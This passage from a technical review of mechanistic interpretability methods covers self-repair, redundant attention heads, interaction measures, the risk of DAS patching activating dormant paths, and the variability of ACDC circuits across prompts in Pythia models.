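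Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, reports a possible case of self-repair in Pythia 1B. Xu removed a group of heads that tended to focus their attention on the same examples, and compared the effects with those of removing five random groups of the same size. On natural text, the effect on the correct token's logit was 52.5 standard deviations beyond the random groups' average, but the effect on the loss was only 1.95. Xu suggests that later components partly reconstructed the missing signal.

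That explanation is plausible, but removing the heads could instead have lowered all the logits by about the same amount. This would leave the loss almost unchanged, because the loss depends only on differences between the tokens' logits. Measuring whether later heads increased their contributions would help to decide between these explanations. The standard deviation is also only a rough estimate, because it comes from five random groups.

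### Redundant senders and joint ablation

Two senders can hide each other's importance even if no later head compensates. Suppose each adds 6 to a receiver's score for the same token, and the receiver can also attend to nine other positions, all with scores of zero.

| Active senders | Score of the token | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 0.9999 |
| Either one | 6 | 0.98 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.10 |

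Removing either sender alone lowers the attention weight by only 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.90. A researcher who tested one edge at a time would wrongly conclude that neither sender mattered.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, measure how far a joint effect differs from the sum of the individual ones. For two signals a and b, the interaction is

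$$I = f(a,b) - \bar f(a,\cdot) - \bar f(\cdot,b) + \bar f$$

Here f(a,b) is the result with both signals intact. The next two terms are the average results when only a or only b is intact and the other signal comes from random prompts. The last term is the average when both come from random prompts. If the effects of the two signals add up, I is zero. When signals are replaced with zeros instead, the example gives −0.86, so each sender adds much less when the other is present.

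This problem arises in real networks. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, removing heads one at a time identified only one of the three first-layer heads that could guide an induction head. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, found a similar pattern among the heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. Patching name-position information in the layer's combined attention output produced the intended answer about 48 per cent of the time. Patching a single head never did, and patching heads 8.6 and 8.10 together did so less than 20 per cent of the time.

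Part of that pattern comes from the metric, which counts a patch only if it changes which name the model prefers. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference instead and found significant effects for individual inhibition heads, including 8.6 and 8.10. A head can therefore contribute a useful share of a signal and still score zero if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

The compute needed to test combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has about 1.3 million ways to choose two senders that feed the same receiver input, not counting groups of three or more. To reduce the compute, MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing a whole group at once and comparing the effect with the sum of the individual effects. A mismatch proves that some members interact but does not identify them. A match could mean that there are no interactions or that they cancel.

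### Rare interactions

Averaging over prompts can hide a link that matters on only a few of them. If a link raises the logit difference by 2.7 on 1 prompt in 1,000 and has no effect on the others, its average effect is 0.0027. A search that discards links with small average effects would almost certainly discard this one.

Reporting the largest effects alongside the mean helps only if the sample includes a prompt where the link is active. If the link is active on about one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 200 prompts has an 82 per cent chance of including none of them. A researcher would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

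Activation-conditioned scores can reduce the compute needed for the search, because one forward run gives the contributions along every edge. A researcher could run the model on 100,000 texts, select the 100 where a given sender contributes most to the receiver, and patch only those. The selected texts would be much better candidates for patching than a random sample, although the contributions alone would not establish that the link matters.

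### States the model never meets

A positive result can also come from a mechanism that the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions produce internal vectors unlike those that occur naturally. This is harmless if later components ignore the unusual part, but an unnatural vector can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour.

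Zero ablation is risky because it also removes any constant offset that later heads rely on, and so can give them inputs that never occurred in training.

Signals from real prompts can also form an unnatural combination. Suppose a researcher patches one inhibition head with its output from a prompt in which the names are reversed. That head now signals the opposite position from the other three, which may never happen on ordinary IOI prompts. The experiment then measures how the name movers respond to conflicting signals, and they may respond differently when all four signals match.

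Harmless cases are hard to tell from harmful ones because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

### Patching a dormant path

Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole vector. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

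Now run the network on 1 and patch in a signal from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units:

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the original run and (5, 0, 5) in the other.
2. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs. Patching along the diagonal adds half of this difference to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5.

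The patch succeeds without changing the unit that normally carries the signal. It uses the first unit's difference between the inputs to activate the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect on the IOI task. At the last token, they used DAS to learn two directions for name position, one in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space have no effect on its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

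| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, the ignored part is the part that the three name movers' query matrices do not read, and removing it makes little difference. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its ignored part, and patching the whole MLP vector slightly helps the model choose the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This is strong evidence that a learned direction can be effective without revealing anything the MLP learned.

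Wu and colleagues dispute both the term "illusion" and the test for it. In the toy network, they apply the test to the third unit, which is the genuine path, and find that it retains only 20 per cent of its effect once the part that the output ignores is removed. The test would therefore reject a correct explanation. However, they get that figure by leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires scaling it back to length one, which restores the full effect for both the third unit and the illusory direction. The test can't distinguish the two in this network because the output responds to only one direction. An MLP's output matrix responds to many more, so the test can be more informative there.

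Another objection is that the effect is small. The MLP direction changed the preferred name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Reducing a typical logit difference of 3.5 by 46.7 per cent cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. The rate of changed answers and the reduction in logit difference are both accurate metrics, but they lead to quite different conclusions about the same patch.

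Wu and colleagues also argue that a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. That seems right as a claim about what a network can do. Showing that two heads interact in normal operation requires more evidence, because a dormant path carries no useful signal until an intervention activates it.

Path patching a sender's whole output avoids this problem because it does not require choosing a direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* recommends comparing the effect of patching part of a signal with that of patching the whole vector at the same place. If patching the whole vector has no effect, an effect from patching a learned direction is not evidence that the model uses that place. The paper also recommends freezing attention to test whether the effect depends on changes in where heads attend.

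In one of its examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given a film review. Patching a learned direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 86 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole input, while patching the whole vector produced only about 10 per cent. Freezing attention removed 89 per cent of the learned direction's effect. A researcher who measured only that effect might infer a strong query or key link that the model barely uses.

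However, patching part of a vector can have a larger effect than patching the whole vector without activating a dormant path, because the rest of the vector may push the output the other way. Patching the residual stream direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole vector, yet Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that this direction is genuine. The inhibition heads write to it, and 91 per cent of its length lies in the subspace that the name movers' queries read, compared with about 50 per cent for a random direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches in the residual stream and checking which components write and read the direction, instead of relying on the change in the answer alone.

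### How circuits vary with the prompts

Even a sound intervention may identify only one of several sets of edges that can do the same task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. The task stays the same while the words' frequency in the training data varies.

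The study used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition in five Pythia models. For each condition, it generated three independent sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set, which produced 75 circuits. The table shows the overlap between circuits, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It also shows the universal core, the edges that appear in all five conditions.

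| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Core as share of circuit edges | Circuit accuracy kept by the core alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 74% | 71% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 51% | 67% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 36% | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 39% | 45% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 27% | 14% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlap almost as much as circuits from the same band, so most of the variation comes from repeating the search on new prompts rather than from word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits found in separate searches on the same band share less than 40 per cent of their combined edges. Yet when a circuit found on one set of prompts is tested on another set from the same band, its accuracy is 99 to 102 per cent of the original.

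The universal core is too small to do the whole task, especially in larger models. Adding the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99 per cent of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different sets of edges can perform the same task and that small differences between prompts can determine which set the search keeps. The results are also consistent with the model having several independent routes to the answer, but they don't establish this.

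Their evidence on transfer between bands is less consistent. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They also report that adding the edges specific to one band to the core raises accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on other bands. But the 76-point gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, and they report elsewhere that edges found in only one band add almost nothing. The figures therefore probably include edges that several bands share, which one would expect to transfer.

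A control experiment makes the main conclusion more convincing because it shows that the method can detect different mechanisms, at least in a simple case. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

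The replacement signal also affected which edges seemed useful. In Pythia 410M, adding the band-specific edges to the core raised accuracy by 45 percentage points when signals from other prompts replaced the missing ones, and by 36 points when averages replaced them. With zeros, the gain was only 0.1 points, because the whole circuit performed close to chance. A researcher who used only zeros might have concluded that these edges contribute nothing.

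Given these results, a search shows only that an edge was worth keeping for one task, one set of prompts and one kind of replacement. An edge may be missing from the circuit because the search kept a substitute. To claim more broadly that an edge is part of the model's mechanism, researchers need evidence that it recurs across repeated searches and affects the model on different kinds of prompts.

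The test must also isolate the edge. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each component in the core, the core's accuracy in Pythia 1.4B rose by 85 percentage points. Success with whole heads is therefore little evidence about any particular connection between them. An edge that recurs may also carry different information each time, as Franco and colleagues found when they changed the order of the names in IOI prompts.

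Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency in one family of models, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, so changes in sentence structure or task could produce larger differences. They also combined all token positions when deciding whether to keep an edge, so two circuits could share an edge but use it at different positions.

### Using the weights to choose experiments

Weight scores don't depend on a task or a set of prompts, so researchers can use them to choose tests that a task-based search would leave out. They are particularly useful for finding redundant senders. Taking the five highest-scoring senders for each of GPT-2 small's 396 receiver inputs gives 3,960 pairs to ablate together, instead of 1.3 million. Some high-scoring senders will use different directions and carry different information, so comparing their individual components could narrow the list.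 Testing only these pairs would miss redundant signals that travel through other heads or MLPs.

The weights can also suggest prompts. Once a researcher has found a component that links two heads, the direction it reads indicates which texts might activate it. Searching for such texts could reveal a rare interaction that a random sample would miss. The same direction can help researchers choose a counterfactual, which is useful only if it changes the sender's signal along a direction that the receiver reads. Investigating the link from 8.3 to 9.9 led Merullo and colleagues to sentences about verbs and suitable nouns, which an IOI experiment would never have included.

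There is some evidence that weights and recurring circuits indicate the same links between heads. In the Pythia models above 70M, heads that attend in the induction pattern were especially common in the universal core. These heads also had stronger key composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers.

Suggestions of this kind still need testing, as Xu's results illustrate. Xu used a different signal that also takes little compute, grouping heads by when they focused their attention rather than by their weights. In four tests on two ordinary language models, removing the chosen group damaged predictions more than removing random groups did. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs, the grouping matched the heads' known roles much better than chance, but removing the chosen group improved the model's predictions.
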